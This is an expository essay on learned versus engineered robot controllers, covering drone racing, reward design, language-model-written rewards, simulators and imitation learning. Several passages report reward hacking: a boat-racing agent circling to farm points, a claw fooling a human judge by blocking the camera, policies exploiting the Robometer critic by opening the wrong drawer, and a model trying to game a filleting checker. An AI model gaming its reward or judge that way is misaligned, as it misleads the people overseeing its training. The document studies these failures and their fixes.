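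Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, did this with a racing drone. Their two engineered controllers took the standard approach of planning a path and then following it. Both used model predictive control, in which a computer uses equations describing the drone to predict a short stretch of flight, chooses the best commands for that stretch, carries out the first one and then repeats the process from the drone's new position.

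One engineered controller followed a timetable. Before the flight, a computer spent hours working out the fastest possible lap, including where the drone should be at each moment. During the flight, the controller minimized the drone's distance from that schedule:

J = Σ (‖x − x_ref‖_Q + ‖u − u_ref‖_R)

Here x is the drone's state (its position, speed and orientation), u is the command to its motors, and x_ref and u_ref are the planned values of x and u. The engineers choose Q and R to set how much each kind of error counts. The other engineered controller followed a path with no timetable. It maximized progress along the path minus a penalty for straying from it.

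The learned policy had neither a path nor a timetable. At each step of its training in simulation, it earned this reward:

r = ‖g − p_before‖ − ‖g − p_now‖ − 0.01‖ω‖

Here g is the centre of the next gate and p is the drone's position, so the first two terms measure how much closer the drone has come to the gate. The last term is a small penalty for turning quickly. The policy also lost 10 points for crashing and gained 10 for finishing.

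All three controllers came from the same simple equations of the drone. Song and colleagues tested them in a simulator that used those equations, then in a more realistic simulator, and finally on a physical drone. Each entry gives the average lap time and the share of successful flights:

| Test | Timetable | Path without timetable | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s (44%) | 5.03 s (76%) | 5.14 s (100%) |
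| Realistic simulator | no finish (0%) | 5.34 s (20%) | 5.26 s (100%) |
| Physical drone | no finish (0%) | 5.54 s (50%) | 5.35 s (85%) |

The simulated tests used 50 random starting positions. Even the simple simulator included a 40-millisecond delay and random changes to thrust and drag, which explains why the engineered controllers often crashed in it. When they did finish there, they were faster than the learned policy. The timetable was the fastest of all when the equations were nearly right, but it didn't work otherwise.

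Engineers had already found ways to make both methods work on a real drone. When the planner assumed less thrust than the motors could deliver, the timetable controller finished every flight, but its laps took 6.12 seconds. The path-following controller averaged 5.8 seconds after an expert tuned it by hand at the track. These versions are a better comparison for the learned policy than the ones that crashed. Its laps took 5.35 seconds, about 13% and 8% less time than theirs. But the learned policy failed in 15% of its real flights, so anyone who needed every flight to finish might still have preferred the timetable controller.

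### Why the fastest plan is fragile

A plan for the fastest possible lap uses all of the motors' thrust at every moment, because any thrust held in reserve could have saved time. This leaves no thrust for correcting mistakes.

A drone flying in a level circle of radius r at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. If its propellers can accelerate it sideways at no more than 20 metres per second squared, the highest speed it can hold around a half-circle with a radius of 5 metres is √(20 × 5) = 10 metres per second. The fastest plan flies at exactly this speed and takes 1.57 seconds.

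If the battery voltage drops and the propellers can manage only 18 metres per second squared, the tightest circle the drone can fly at 10 metres per second has a radius of 100/18 ≈ 5.56 metres. The drone then comes out of the turn about 1.1 metres wide of the plan, which is enough to miss a gate 1.5 metres across. The controller detects the error at once and commands more sideways thrust, but this feedback hardly helps because the propellers are already at their limit. Braking would tighten the turn, but it also takes thrust, and it puts the drone behind schedule, which the controller treats as another error to correct.

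Engineers can keep a reserve by planning as if the limit were 18. The planned speed then falls to about 9.5 metres per second, and the half-circle takes 1.66 seconds, about 5% longer. The drone can cope with a 10% loss of thrust, but it flies every turn more slowly, even when nothing goes wrong. A controller can therefore follow an excellent plan closely and still lose, either by crashing or by giving up speed to avoid a crash.

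Song and colleagues found that a policy rewarded for progress flew closer to the centre of each gate than one that followed a timed trajectory, which left it room to drift slightly without colliding. It also had no schedule to catch up with, so if a gust pushed it sideways, it headed for the next gate from wherever it was. A tracking controller would have used thrust unnecessarily to return to its planned path.

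The policy's safety margin was in its position, so it could use all of its thrust. On a more powerful drone, it flew 15 laps without a failure, ran the motors at full throttle and reached 108 kilometres per hour. An old battery lost a lot of voltage during one of these trials, but this only slowed the policy's laps. Controllers that tried to follow a precomputed fastest path on the same drone crashed or missed gates, even after an expert had spent a long time tuning one of them at the track.

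### A better goal, or a better way of reaching it?

To test whether the learning algorithm was just better at finding good commands, Song and colleagues trained a policy on the engineers' own goal of staying close to the timetable. Learning had no advantage with that goal. The policy followed the timetable less accurately than model predictive control did. Both flew the fastest lap in the simple simulator, and both failed in the realistic one.

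Song and colleagues then kept the learning algorithm fixed and changed the goal. The policy that learned to follow the timetable failed in the realistic simulator, while the one that learned to make progress towards the gates passed through them all. Neither policy had trained with random changes to the drone's thrust or drag, so such training cannot explain the difference. They concluded that reinforcement learning did better because "it optimizes a better objective".

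This advantage does not require knowledge beyond the designers' own. People wrote the reward for progress, and it is easy to see why it suits a race better than a reward for keeping to a schedule. Engineers had always wanted the shortest lap time, but they used a planned path because finding the fastest commands for a whole lap takes hours, and a drone in flight needs its next command within milliseconds.

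Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by doing most of the computation before the flight. During the flight, the computer only has to run the latest observation through a network, which is quick. This is partly why the learned policy could use the better goal. *Race to Recovery* describes a similar case in the driving simulator Gran Turismo, where a policy set superhuman lap times. The policy was rewarded for progress along the centre of the track and penalised for hitting walls. Engineers already used essentially the same goal in model predictive control, but the policy pursued it without a planner in between.

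### Effects that the engineers left out

A learned controller might also win because it uses something missing from the engineers' equations. This would be much stronger evidence that it had gone beyond their understanding, but Song's drone is not an example. Its policy trained on the same simple equations its opponents used, so it had no information about the air currents and voltage drops it met on the real drone. It tolerated these effects without using them, as the older ANYmals may have done in mud.

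Designers can deliberately train a controller to tolerate errors in their model. Bahnam and colleagues randomly varied the properties of their simulated drone so that no policy could rely on exact values. For most of the networks, they varied most of the properties by 40% or more. On the fastest real lap, the forces on the drone differed greatly from those in the basic model, at times by more than 30%, but the drone remained stable. The designers knew that their model was wrong and roughly how wrong it might be, although they did not know what those forces would be.

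On Spot, people found the effects missing from the simulator and added them. The first learned policy could sustain only 3.7 metres per second on the real robot. Miller and colleagues noticed that the motors were producing less torque than expected and that the legs were swinging forward too slowly. They recorded the robot carrying out four series of commands, five times each. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted eight numbers in the simulator for joint friction and the motors' torque and speed limits until the simulated movements resembled the recorded ones. A policy trained in the corrected simulator reached 5.2 metres per second.

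The correction therefore accounts for about 40% of the final policy's speed advantage over the default controller (1.5 of 3.6 metres per second). The researchers decided which eight unknown values to look for, and the algorithm found them. The researchers also knew of an effect they had left out, a limit on how the robot distributes electrical power, and could see it slowing the legs. An engineer writing a conventional controller could use the same measurements.

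Ace comes closest to using facts that nobody supplied. Its simulator uses equations to calculate how the ball flies and bounces off the table and racket, and neural networks trained on data from real play correct the results. Sony AI updated both the equations and the corrections with data from matches against strong players. A correction can represent a property of spin or rubber that no engineer has described, and Ace's policy can learn shots that depend on it.

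If Ace could not win without such a correction, and nobody could say what the correction represented, its victories would be evidence against both the performance limit and the knowledge limit. Showing this would require having professionals play a version of Ace trained without the learned corrections. Even then, the correction might represent a familiar effect that the engineers had approximated badly.

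### Sheer computation

Much of the remaining advantage comes from the number of attempts a computer can make, which is more than any engineer could work through by hand. Boston Dynamics ran over a million simulations to train a walking policy for Spot. Sony's team found serves for Ace by having a program search simulated serving motions for ones with high speed and spin, then trying the best on the real robot. Boston Dynamics recommends learning for problems that are easy to simulate but whose solutions are hard to describe, much as Ashby did for chess.

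A machine that wins in this way goes beyond what its designers can work out. That is a limit on their understanding, but the machine need not use facts they lacked. Song's policy trained for about ten minutes on an ordinary workstation before it outraced three professional pilots, who had practised on the track for a week. Cameras around the arena also gave it near-perfect information about its position, and it reacted faster than the pilots could. Bigelow's point from 1952, that designers with unlimited time could run the same trials themselves, applies here too.

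Of these possible causes, only learning missing effects from its own data could show that a robot uses knowledge its designers don't have. If the robot wins because it was trained on a better goal, the designers had to settle for a substitute for that goal. If it wins through heavy computation, they couldn't work out all the consequences of what they knew. Either advantage is enough to beat the best controller engineers have written. In Song's 2023 experiment, a learned policy beat two engineered methods on one track. A later engineered controller might do better by flying through the middle of the gates, as the learned policy did.

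### When both sides get the same tuning

Researchers who develop a learned controller have a reason to spend more effort on it than on the controller they compare it with. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, found that this had distorted comparisons in research on quadrotors, drones with four propellers. Four of the earlier papers they surveyed tested a learned policy against a classical controller. In all four, the researchers had optimized only the policy for the score used in the comparison. Some of the classical controllers were simply the software that came with a commercial drone.

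Kunapuli and colleagues list two more kinds of unequal treatment. Researchers often trained the learned policies on the kind of path used in the test but tuned the classical controller on something easier, such as hovering. Some policies also received information about the path ahead, which the classical controller did not get or could not use properly.

Kunapuli and colleagues removed these differences and repeated the comparison on a quadrotor with a fixed arm, whose tip had to follow a moving target. The classical controller works in stages that an engineer can follow. It compares the actual and desired positions, calculates the acceleration that would correct the error, tilts the drone to produce that acceleration and sets the thrust. Only eight numbers need tuning, to set how strongly the controller reacts to each kind of error. People usually tune them by hand until the drone flies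 well enough. The researchers had a program search for the best values, using the same score used to train the neural network.

Most of the network's advantage disappeared. It still recovered faster from disturbances, which made it better on agile tasks, but the classical controller had a smaller error once the drone had settled and so did better on slow ones. With eight well-chosen parameters, the classical controller matched a network with three layers of 256 units on much of the work.

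This fits Song and colleagues' result when they gave both methods the timetable. The task in Kunapuli's experiment was to follow a path, so the classical controller could optimize the real goal directly. In a race, following a path is only a means to a fast lap. Kunapuli and colleagues treat unequal access to the goal as a flaw in a comparison, but Song and colleagues treat it as their main finding, because standard optimal control cannot optimize the reward for progress.

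Both positions are reasonable, but Song's engineered controllers could have been tuned more thoroughly. An expert tuned the path-following controller by hand, but a computer could have searched for the settings that gave the best lap times across thousands of simulated flights with varying thrust and drag. Kunapuli and colleagues cite earlier work that tuned a model predictive controller automatically and found that the best settings changed from one part of a flight to another. An engineered controller tuned this way might close some of the 8% gap, but it would also be partly learned, because a computer would have chosen its settings.

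### Controllers that are partly learned

Many of the best robots already combine learned and model-based control. Spot's production controller used to run dozens of model predictive controllers at once, each with a different pattern of steps, and pick the one with the highest score. This took a lot of computing power, and changing the scoring formula to fix one kind of fall risked causing others. Boston Dynamics replaced this selection step with a learned policy and kept the model-based controller for what it already did well. The company tested the new controller on a fleet of robots that runs more than 2,000 hours a week, and reports that Spot now falls less often, even on very slippery ground.

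Boston Dynamics says that combining a learned policy with a model-based controller "largely imposes the limitations of the modeling on the full control system". The company's original model-based controller assumes, for example, that the legs move in a regular rhythm. When the company paired a learned policy with a model-based controller that did not make this assumption, Spot climbed boxes more than 70 centimetres high, taller than the robot's normal walking height of 61 centimetres.

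*RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026) also removes the regular rhythm. Its controller, which combines learning with model predictive control, ran on robots weighing 50 to 120 kilograms, some with wheels as well as legs, and produced stepping patterns that did not repeat. It worked on the real robots without random variation in training or later adjustment. Song's policy also moved to a real drone without adjustment, but many purely learned controllers need random variation in training to work outside simulation. The paper's tests took place on flat ground, where the written equations are most likely to hold.

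Even the champion drones are only partly learned. *SkyDreamer* (2025) calls them "modular pipelines of classical algorithms". In the Delft system, one neural network finds the gates in the camera image and another chooses the motor commands. Between them, a conventional program combines the position of the gates with a written model of the drone to estimate where the drone is. This program kept working when half the images were corrupted and when violent turns pushed the motion sensors past their maximum reading. The victory in Abu Dhabi therefore depended on engineering as well as learning.

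### Outside the training conditions

The learned part also caused one clear weakness. When four autonomous drones raced together at Abu Dhabi, the Delft drone came third because its system had no way to avoid the others. Its simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates badly, since it did not properly represent the position errors that come from the camera.

Changes in the surroundings can also reduce a robot's lead. The drone in *On Your Own* (2025) outperformed professional pilots in an arena with equipment that measured its true position, and the team used those measurements to fine-tune its software. In an arena without that equipment, which human pilots don't need, the drone was only competitive with a champion.

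After an 8.86-second run in August 2026, Tiangong Ultra hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell, with sparks flying from its waist, according to ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026). Dennis Hong, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, says in the article that the harder questions are whether such robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes.

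Boston Dynamics deals with such failures one at a time. When a robot in its test fleet falls, engineers try to recreate the fall in the simulator. They add it to the situations used to train or test the policy only if they can reproduce it.

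## What do designers still supply through goals, simulators and examples?

The engineers who recreate Spot's falls no longer write its steps, but they still decide which situations it practises in. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, thinks people overlook this kind of work. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), he called it "sleight of hand" to say that AI succeeds without people in the loop, because people have only moved their effort into data sets, network designs and training procedures. If he is right, designers' understanding may still limit what a robot can learn, through these choices rather than through hand-written steps.

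Brooks was replying to *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that building researchers' understanding of a problem into a program helps at first but later holds it back, and that general methods that use more computing power eventually win. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton wanted agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

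Brooks's main counterexample was the convolutional network, which labels images. It applies the same small pattern detectors at every place in a picture, so it recognizes a cat in the corner as easily as one in the middle. People designed it that way, and Brooks estimated that making a network learn this would take many times more computation. He also mentioned a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. More labelled pictures might prevent that mistake, but Brooks counted preparing them as another way of building knowledge in.

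Sutton had already listed convolution among the few ideas that modern vision networks keep, so the two agree on the facts but disagree about how much they matter. To design a convolutional network, people have to know that objects can appear anywhere in a picture, but not what distinguishes a cat from a dog. Similarly, the programmer of the clicking lock knew that the wheels click but didn't know any of the digits. The important question for a robot is how much its designers have to know to supply its goals, simulators and examples.

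### The judgement in a reward

The reward for Song and colleagues' racing drone is short, but it reflects a good deal of judgement by its designers. It covers only progress towards the next gate (measured in metres), fast turning, crashing and finishing.

The drone cannot exploit the progress term by flying in a circle, because its gains and losses cancel. If dₜ is the drone's distance from the gate at step t, the gains and losses add up to (d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (dₙ₋₁ − dₙ) = d₀ − dₙ, which depends only on the first and last distances.

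A less careful choice of goal can produce the wrong behavior. Dharna and colleagues retell the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that also gives points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers trained an agent to maximize the game's score, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. But the targets reappear, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but scored about 20% more than human players.

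The other terms of the drone's reward set trade-offs. The penalty for a crash equals the reward for 10 metres of progress, which takes half a second at 72 kilometres per hour. A drone that crashes also loses whatever reward it would have received on the rest of the flight. That may be about right for a racing drone in an empty arena, but not for one above a crowd. The reward has no terms for noise or bystanders. Its designers had to judge what matters in a race and how much, but they didn't have to know the fastest way around the track.

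### Fooling the judge

Many goals, such as folding a shirt neatly, are hard to put into a formula, so researchers sometimes have a person or a trained network judge the robot's attempts. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, a person watched pairs of video clips and picked the one in which a robot claw came closer to grasping an object. The camera showed the scene from only one side, and the robot learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

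A network that judges videos can make similar mistakes. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied Robometer, a network that looks at eight images of a robot's attempt and estimates the probability that it followed its instruction. The instruction was to open the middle drawer, and an upper drawer was already partly open. They trained policies in simulation and then ran them on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each row of this table:

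| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed, and opened the upper drawer further |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's estimate | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's own measurement of the task | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer's estimate on corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer ranked a success above an attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Engineers who looked only at the success rate would still have thought that training with Robometer had worked. Checking its overall accuracy might not have alerted them either, because it ranked a success above a failure about 85% of the time. Most failures were fumbles that opened nothing, which are easy to spot.

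Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a standard result about training that keeps a policy close to its starting behaviour:

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(score/β)

Here β sets how strongly training limits changes to the policy. In simulation, the starting policy opened the right drawer in about 17% of attempts, the wrong one in 14% and neither in 69%. Suppose Robometer gives both kinds of opening the same score, high enough to double their weight relative to opening neither. The weights become 34, 28 and 69, which add up to 131. The right drawer's share therefore rises to 26% and the wrong drawer's to 21%, while the share of attempts that open neither falls to 53%. In the actual simulated runs, the right and wrong drawers' shares rose to about 27% and 25%.

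Luo and colleagues used the rule to predict which of three arrangements Robometer training would spoil on a second task, stacking a cube next to a decoy. In that arrangement, the share of attempts that stacked the decoy rose from 20% to 69%, but it did not rise in the other two. The rule also led them to a repair. They edited each attempt's images to put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, then had Robometer score the edited images. Moving the wrong drawer no longer earned any reward, as the last row of the table shows. The repair needs no human labels, but people had to diagnose the fault before they could design it.

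In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) distinguish rewards based on human "prejudgement" from grounded rewards. An expert giving the first kind rates an action without seeing its consequences, while grounded rewards measure those consequences. They argue that the first kind usually limits how well an agent can perform, because the agent cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. The drawer experiment gives some support to this argument, since the measured reward raised successes without also raising wrong-drawer failures.

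The measured reward still depends on people, who decided that success means opening the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. Defining success this way takes much less knowledge than opening a drawer with a robot arm, just as Ashby's designer could recognize checkmate without being a good player. Choosing what to measure is harder for a goal like "improve my fitness". Silver and Sutton suggest that a network could combine signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, then adjust the combination when the user is dissatisfied. They present this as a sketch, and a user who is easily pleased could give the network misleading feedback, much as the single camera gave the judge of the claw a misleading view.

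### Rewards that language models write

Since 2023, language models have taken over part of the work of writing rewards. Most later methods follow Eureka, a system from NVIDIA. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of programs that AI models write for robots, describes its procedure. A language model writes 16 candidate rewards as computer code, and a simulator trains a policy on each. The language model then uses training statistics for each reward term to write the next batch. Eureka's rewards outperformed human experts' rewards on 83% of tasks across 29 simulated environments. Without the statistics, its average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

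Eureka chose between its candidate rewards using a measure of how well each trained policy did the task, which people had already written. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls this a serious limitation, because Eureka could refine a reward but not define good performance. Still, Eureka automated the part that takes the most expertise, which is writing the reward used in training. A final measure can be as simple as the distance walked, but a training reward has to give a robot that keeps falling over some indication of what to try next.

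By October 2026 there were enough successors for *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) to implement 14 methods and rerun six of them under matched budgets. A typical search trained 40 policies in five rounds. Li, Luo and colleagues report that REvolve did best on all but one group of tasks, but that most of the other differences were too small to separate the methods. The original REvolve ranks policies by asking people which of two videos they prefer. Of the 30 design choices tested in the comparison, four clearly helped, including selecting rewards by task success.

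The comparison also measured how well scores reflected good behaviour. On a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the correlation between the score and people's ratings of task completion was 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement). On simulated humanoids it was only 0.26. Of 67 policies for humanoid walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. Li, Luo and colleagues report similar failures elsewhere, such as a machine-written reward for folding a chair that encouraged the robot to unfold it.

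The Reward Design Agent addresses this by giving the model images of the trained behaviour as well as the numbers. On the humanoid tasks, another language model scored the match between behaviour and instruction at 0.70, compared with 0.47 for a version of Eureka that used only numbers. But a model that judges from images can also make mistakes, as Robometer did.

Language models can now supply the measure of success as well. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes a small version of Eureka in which GPT-6 Astra builds the practice environment, writes the evaluator and compares the candidates. Someone then has to check the evaluator. In Gym-Anything for Robotics, AI agents built 25 simulations and other agents audited them, including one that tried to break each simulation using only moves the robot was allowed to make. That agent found a real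 defect in about three quarters of them. In a simulated filleting task, a model put the uncut fish in the pan, expecting the program to check only for the fish's frame, but it got no reward.

*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) uses no reward and has a language model rewrite the robot's control code after each trial. This is faster and cheaper than training a new policy for every change, and people can read the resulting code, but its peak performance is somewhat lower on tasks that benefit from long training.

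People therefore need to know less about how a task works than they did when they tuned every term by hand. They still have to recognize success, or notice when a machine's measure of it is wrong, and for humanoids the scores are a poor guide to that. Li, Luo and colleagues think the need for evidence of success increasingly limits the whole field, because programs are getting easier to write while checking what they do on a robot is still difficult.

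### What a simulator has to get right

In the 1990s, it took 65 hours, at 39 minutes per generation, to evolve a controller that let a real Khepera, a small wheeled robot, move around without hitting things. Jakobi (1997) gives this example in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* and explains that simulation is no easy substitute, because a simulator represents only some features of the world and represents those inaccurately.

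Jakobi, of the University of Sussex, pointed out that a simulator has to be accurate only in the features a controller relies on, whereas most researchers tried to make theirs as complete and accurate as possible. If a robot has only sonar, nobody needs to simulate the colour of its surroundings. Programmers also fill gaps in a simulator with arbitrary details, and a controller that comes to depend on one of these will probably fail on the real robot.

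*Robot Space Exploration by Trial and Error* (Jakobi, Husbands and Smith, 1998) summarizes Jakobi's remedy in three steps. First, the designers choose a small set of interactions that are enough for the task, such as how infrared sensors respond to nearby objects, and model them. Next, they vary everything else in the simulator at random from trial to trial, so widely that a controller can succeed only by ignoring it. Finally, they vary the modeled interactions too, enough that a successful controller has to tolerate errors in the model but not so much that nothing evolves.

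Jakobi claimed that with enough variation of the right kind, it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete the simulator is. He tested this with simulators that were little more than tables of numbers. A Khepera robot that was evolved in one of them performed a simple memory task in the real world. Another robot, which moved a camera on an overhead frame, told a triangle from a square in very noisy conditions and steered towards the triangle.

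Researchers now call this method domain randomization. Suppose a robot has to slide a puck to a mark one metre away, and its simulator gives the floor a friction coefficient of 0.3. The robot learns to launch the puck at √(2 × 0.3 × 9.8 × 1) ≈ 2.4 metres per second. If the real floor's coefficient is 0.4, the puck stops after 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 metres. If the simulator instead varies the coefficient between 0.2 and 0.4 from trial to trial, no single launch speed works in every trial. Training then favours a gentler push followed by a correction, provided the robot can see the puck and touch it more than once. That behaviour may work even on a floor outside the simulated range.

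The method makes a controller reliable by stopping it from depending on anything its designers did not deliberately model, which is a drawback for anyone who hopes robots will go beyond what their designers understand. The tone circuit that Thompson evolved had no such restriction. A policy with a memory can still estimate how slippery a particular floor is, but only if its designers thought to vary the friction.

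Language models can choose what to vary and by how much. Li, Luo and colleagues describe DrEureka, a successor to Eureka that writes both the reward and the randomization ranges for a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. A reward that Eureka had found in simulation alone produced a policy that did not move the real robot forward. For DrEureka, people told the model to consider safety when writing the reward, and the resulting policy reached 1.21 metres per second without any randomization. With the ranges the model had chosen, the best policy reached 1.83, compared with 1.32 for the human-designed version. To help the model choose these ranges, DrEureka first uses an initial policy to work out plausible values for the physical parameters, then gives them to the model. Without this step, 15 of 16 sets of ranges led to jerky or unsafe movements.

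Writing a whole simulator is harder. In a test called Video2World, AI agents watched a video of a robot or a person and wrote a working simulator of the scene. The best agent's simulators succeeded on 25.5% of tasks, compared with 58.8% for a reference version that had human help and extra information. The agent that reproduced the shapes of objects most accurately was not the one whose simulators completed the most tasks, so a simulator that looks right may still get the physics wrong.

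### Learning the simulator, or doing without one

A simulator can also be a network trained on recordings to predict how the world responds to each action. Ace's simulator is partly learned in this way, so the policy might pick up a fact from it that the designers didn't know. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to keep correcting their learned models as they gather experience.

Learned simulators have their own reality gap because they are reliable only near the situations in their data. A policy in training tends to exploit their errors, as happened with the fireballs in the imitation of Doom. People also still choose which sensors record the data. If friction changes with humidity and no sensor measures humidity, the network can at best learn the floor's average behavior or estimate the day's friction from how the robot slips.

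Practice on the real robot avoids the gap completely, because every physical effect is present whether or not anyone knows about it. Jakobi thought this hopeless for behaviours that need thousands of generations. He also worried that batteries run down, machines break, and somebody has to return the robot to the start after each attempt. These problems are smaller for a robot that already performs the task fairly well, and recorded human examples are the usual way to get it that far.

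### Why copying stops short

Imitation learning trains a network to match a person's actions, so a different action counts as an error even if it is faster or more reliable. The network can still become slightly better than its examples when demonstrators make different small mistakes that average out. But if half of the demonstrators steer left around a post and half steer right, the average action is to steer straight into it.

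Robots that learn by copying people often perform worse than the people they copy, because small errors compound. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, builds vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. People controlling the robot remotely took a median of 146 time steps to plug in an Ethernet cable, while the company's model took 228 before it had practised the task.

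Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025) describes a training method, Recap, that adds two sources of data to the demonstrations. One is coaching, in which an expert watches the robot work, takes over when it makes a mistake and shows it how to recover. This is a form of the usual remedy for compounding errors, but the company points out that the expert's timing and skill limit how good the corrections can be.

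The other source is the robot's own practice, but it is hard to work out which of many actions led to a success or failure. A robot that can't fit the coffee holder into an espresso machine may have failed because it picked the holder up at a bad angle much earlier. Recap therefore trains a second network to estimate how many steps remain until the task is finished. Suppose the estimate is 100 steps. If it drops to 80 after the robot has taken only 10, those actions were better than expected, and if it rises to 110, they were worse.

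Recap trains the policy on all the actions, including the bad ones, with a label that marks each as good or bad. When the robot is working, Recap gives the policy the "good" label, so the policy can become better than the data it learned from. Practice and coaching on the robot more than doubled both the success rate for making espresso and the number of drinks per hour. The trained robots made espresso drinks from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a home that was new to them, and assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory.

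These results show that robots can improve a great deal on what they learn from copying, but don't compare the robots with their demonstrators. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) makes that comparison. The company kept its large model fixed and added a small network that adjusts the model's proposed movements. Training penalizes the small network for straying far from those proposals unless its estimates of success favour a different action. It also sometimes hides the proposals so that the network cannot just copy them. Because the network is small, it can update hundreds of times per second while the robot practises.

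About 15 minutes of practice, spread over two hours because of resets and other delays, cut the median time for the Ethernet cable task from 228 steps to 66. Half of the robot's trials were faster than every human demonstration in the data set. The method also made the robot faster and more successful at fastening zip ties, plugging in a power cord and driving a tiny screw, which requires aligning a screwdriver to within a millimetre.

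The robot clearly outperformed its examples, but there are two reasons to be cautious about what this implies for the performance limit. The demonstrators were controlling a robot remotely, and a person plugging in the cable by hand might be faster than both them and the learning robot. People also chose the short, difficult stage of the task for the robot to practise. As for the knowledge limit, nobody has shown that the faster movements depend on a fact about plugs that people didn't know. The robot may just have learned to do smoothly what its operators understood but could not do well through the controls.

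Some robots now work without demonstrations of their task. Li, Luo and colleagues describe AMP1, in which a general-purpose AI model controls a robot arm by writing Python code, with no ready-made skills for grasping or placing. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the model, AMP1 succeeded in 104 of 108 trials on twelve real tasks, compared with 30 for an earlier Physical Intelligence model. Only AMP1 could use the robot's error recovery, but without it AMP1 still succeeded 94 times. Brooks could fairly reply that Claude learned from a huge amount of human writing, so people had supplied the knowledge in another form. In most of the survey's comparisons, policies trained on demonstrations still do better than code-writing systems on tasks that closely resemble their training.

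### Can a robot learn dexterity without touch?

In September 2025, Brooks applied his argument to humanoid robots in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Researchers call learning "end-to-end" when one network learns everything between the raw input and the final output. Brooks argued that people choose the input and output, and that the famous successes depended on choosing them well. Speech recognition programs, for instance, do not usually learn from a microphone's raw signal. Engineers first boost the high frequencies, which are important for consonants, cut the sound into pieces of about 25 milliseconds and split each piece into frequency bands. Much of this processing goes back to telephone engineers, who had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs.

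Brooks argues that nobody has done the same for touch because people have never had a technology for recording touch and playing it back. Yet the companies Figure and Tesla planned to teach their humanoids manual skills from videos of people at work. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and a video records none of their signals. Brooks describes a filmed experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetized, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took about four times as long.

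This argument is about the sensing limit, and Sutton's essay doesn't rebut it. He opposed building in knowledge about objects and space, but adding a touch sensor gives the robot data to learn from without building in how to interpret them. If a firm grip and a slipping one look identical to the cameras, computing can't tell them apart, just as it couldn't tell the steel bolt from the plastic one. The robot may be able to tell which grip it has by tugging on the object or measuring the load on its motors, so a lack of touch doesn't make every delicate task impossible. The woman in the film did light her match, though she could still feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her fingers.

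Physical Intelligence's results since then count somewhat against Brooks. In its account of the screwdriver task, the company shows the robot's view through three cameras, mentions no touch sensors, and says the contact is hard to see clearly even from the wrist. In December 2025, it also reported that it had solved a series of very difficult manipulation tasks by fine-tuning its latest model. But the robots in the cable and screwdriver experiments practised one narrow skill at a time, and Brooks's claim is about the general dexterity a humanoid would need to take over human jobs. He allowed that robot hands can look impressive on a single task and then fail to generalize. He also makes clear in the essay that his own company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid companies for investment.

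Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right kind of thing. In his account of reinforcement learning, a policy maps current sensor readings to an action, whereas a person lighting a match seems to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. This objection is weaker against policies with memory, such as the network that learned to walk on three legs. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a model with short-term and long-term memory for tasks that last more than ten minutes.

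Brooks points to an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as a promising start on touch. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres from their own, and moves the robot's fingers by moving theirs. The person feels the forces on the robot's joints while sensors in its fingers and palm record what it touches. A robot that learned from these recordings would have data that no video contains, but only because its designers chose to measure touch and built a hand that could do so.

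## Can machines design robot bodies that people could not?

A robot's body has only the parts that somebody decided to include, such as touch sensors in its hands. *Identifying and Exploiting Structure in Robot Co-Design* (2026) points out that engineers usually design the body and the controller separately, whereas an animal's body and nervous system evolved together. Engineers also tend to build bodies they know how to control, so their understanding may limit a robot before it has learned anything.

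### Why robots are stiff

Most robots are made of rigid parts connected by precise joints. In *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain that engineers chose this form because it makes a robot easy to model and control. If the parts don't bend, the joint angles determine where every point of the robot is, and a sensor in each joint can measure those angles.

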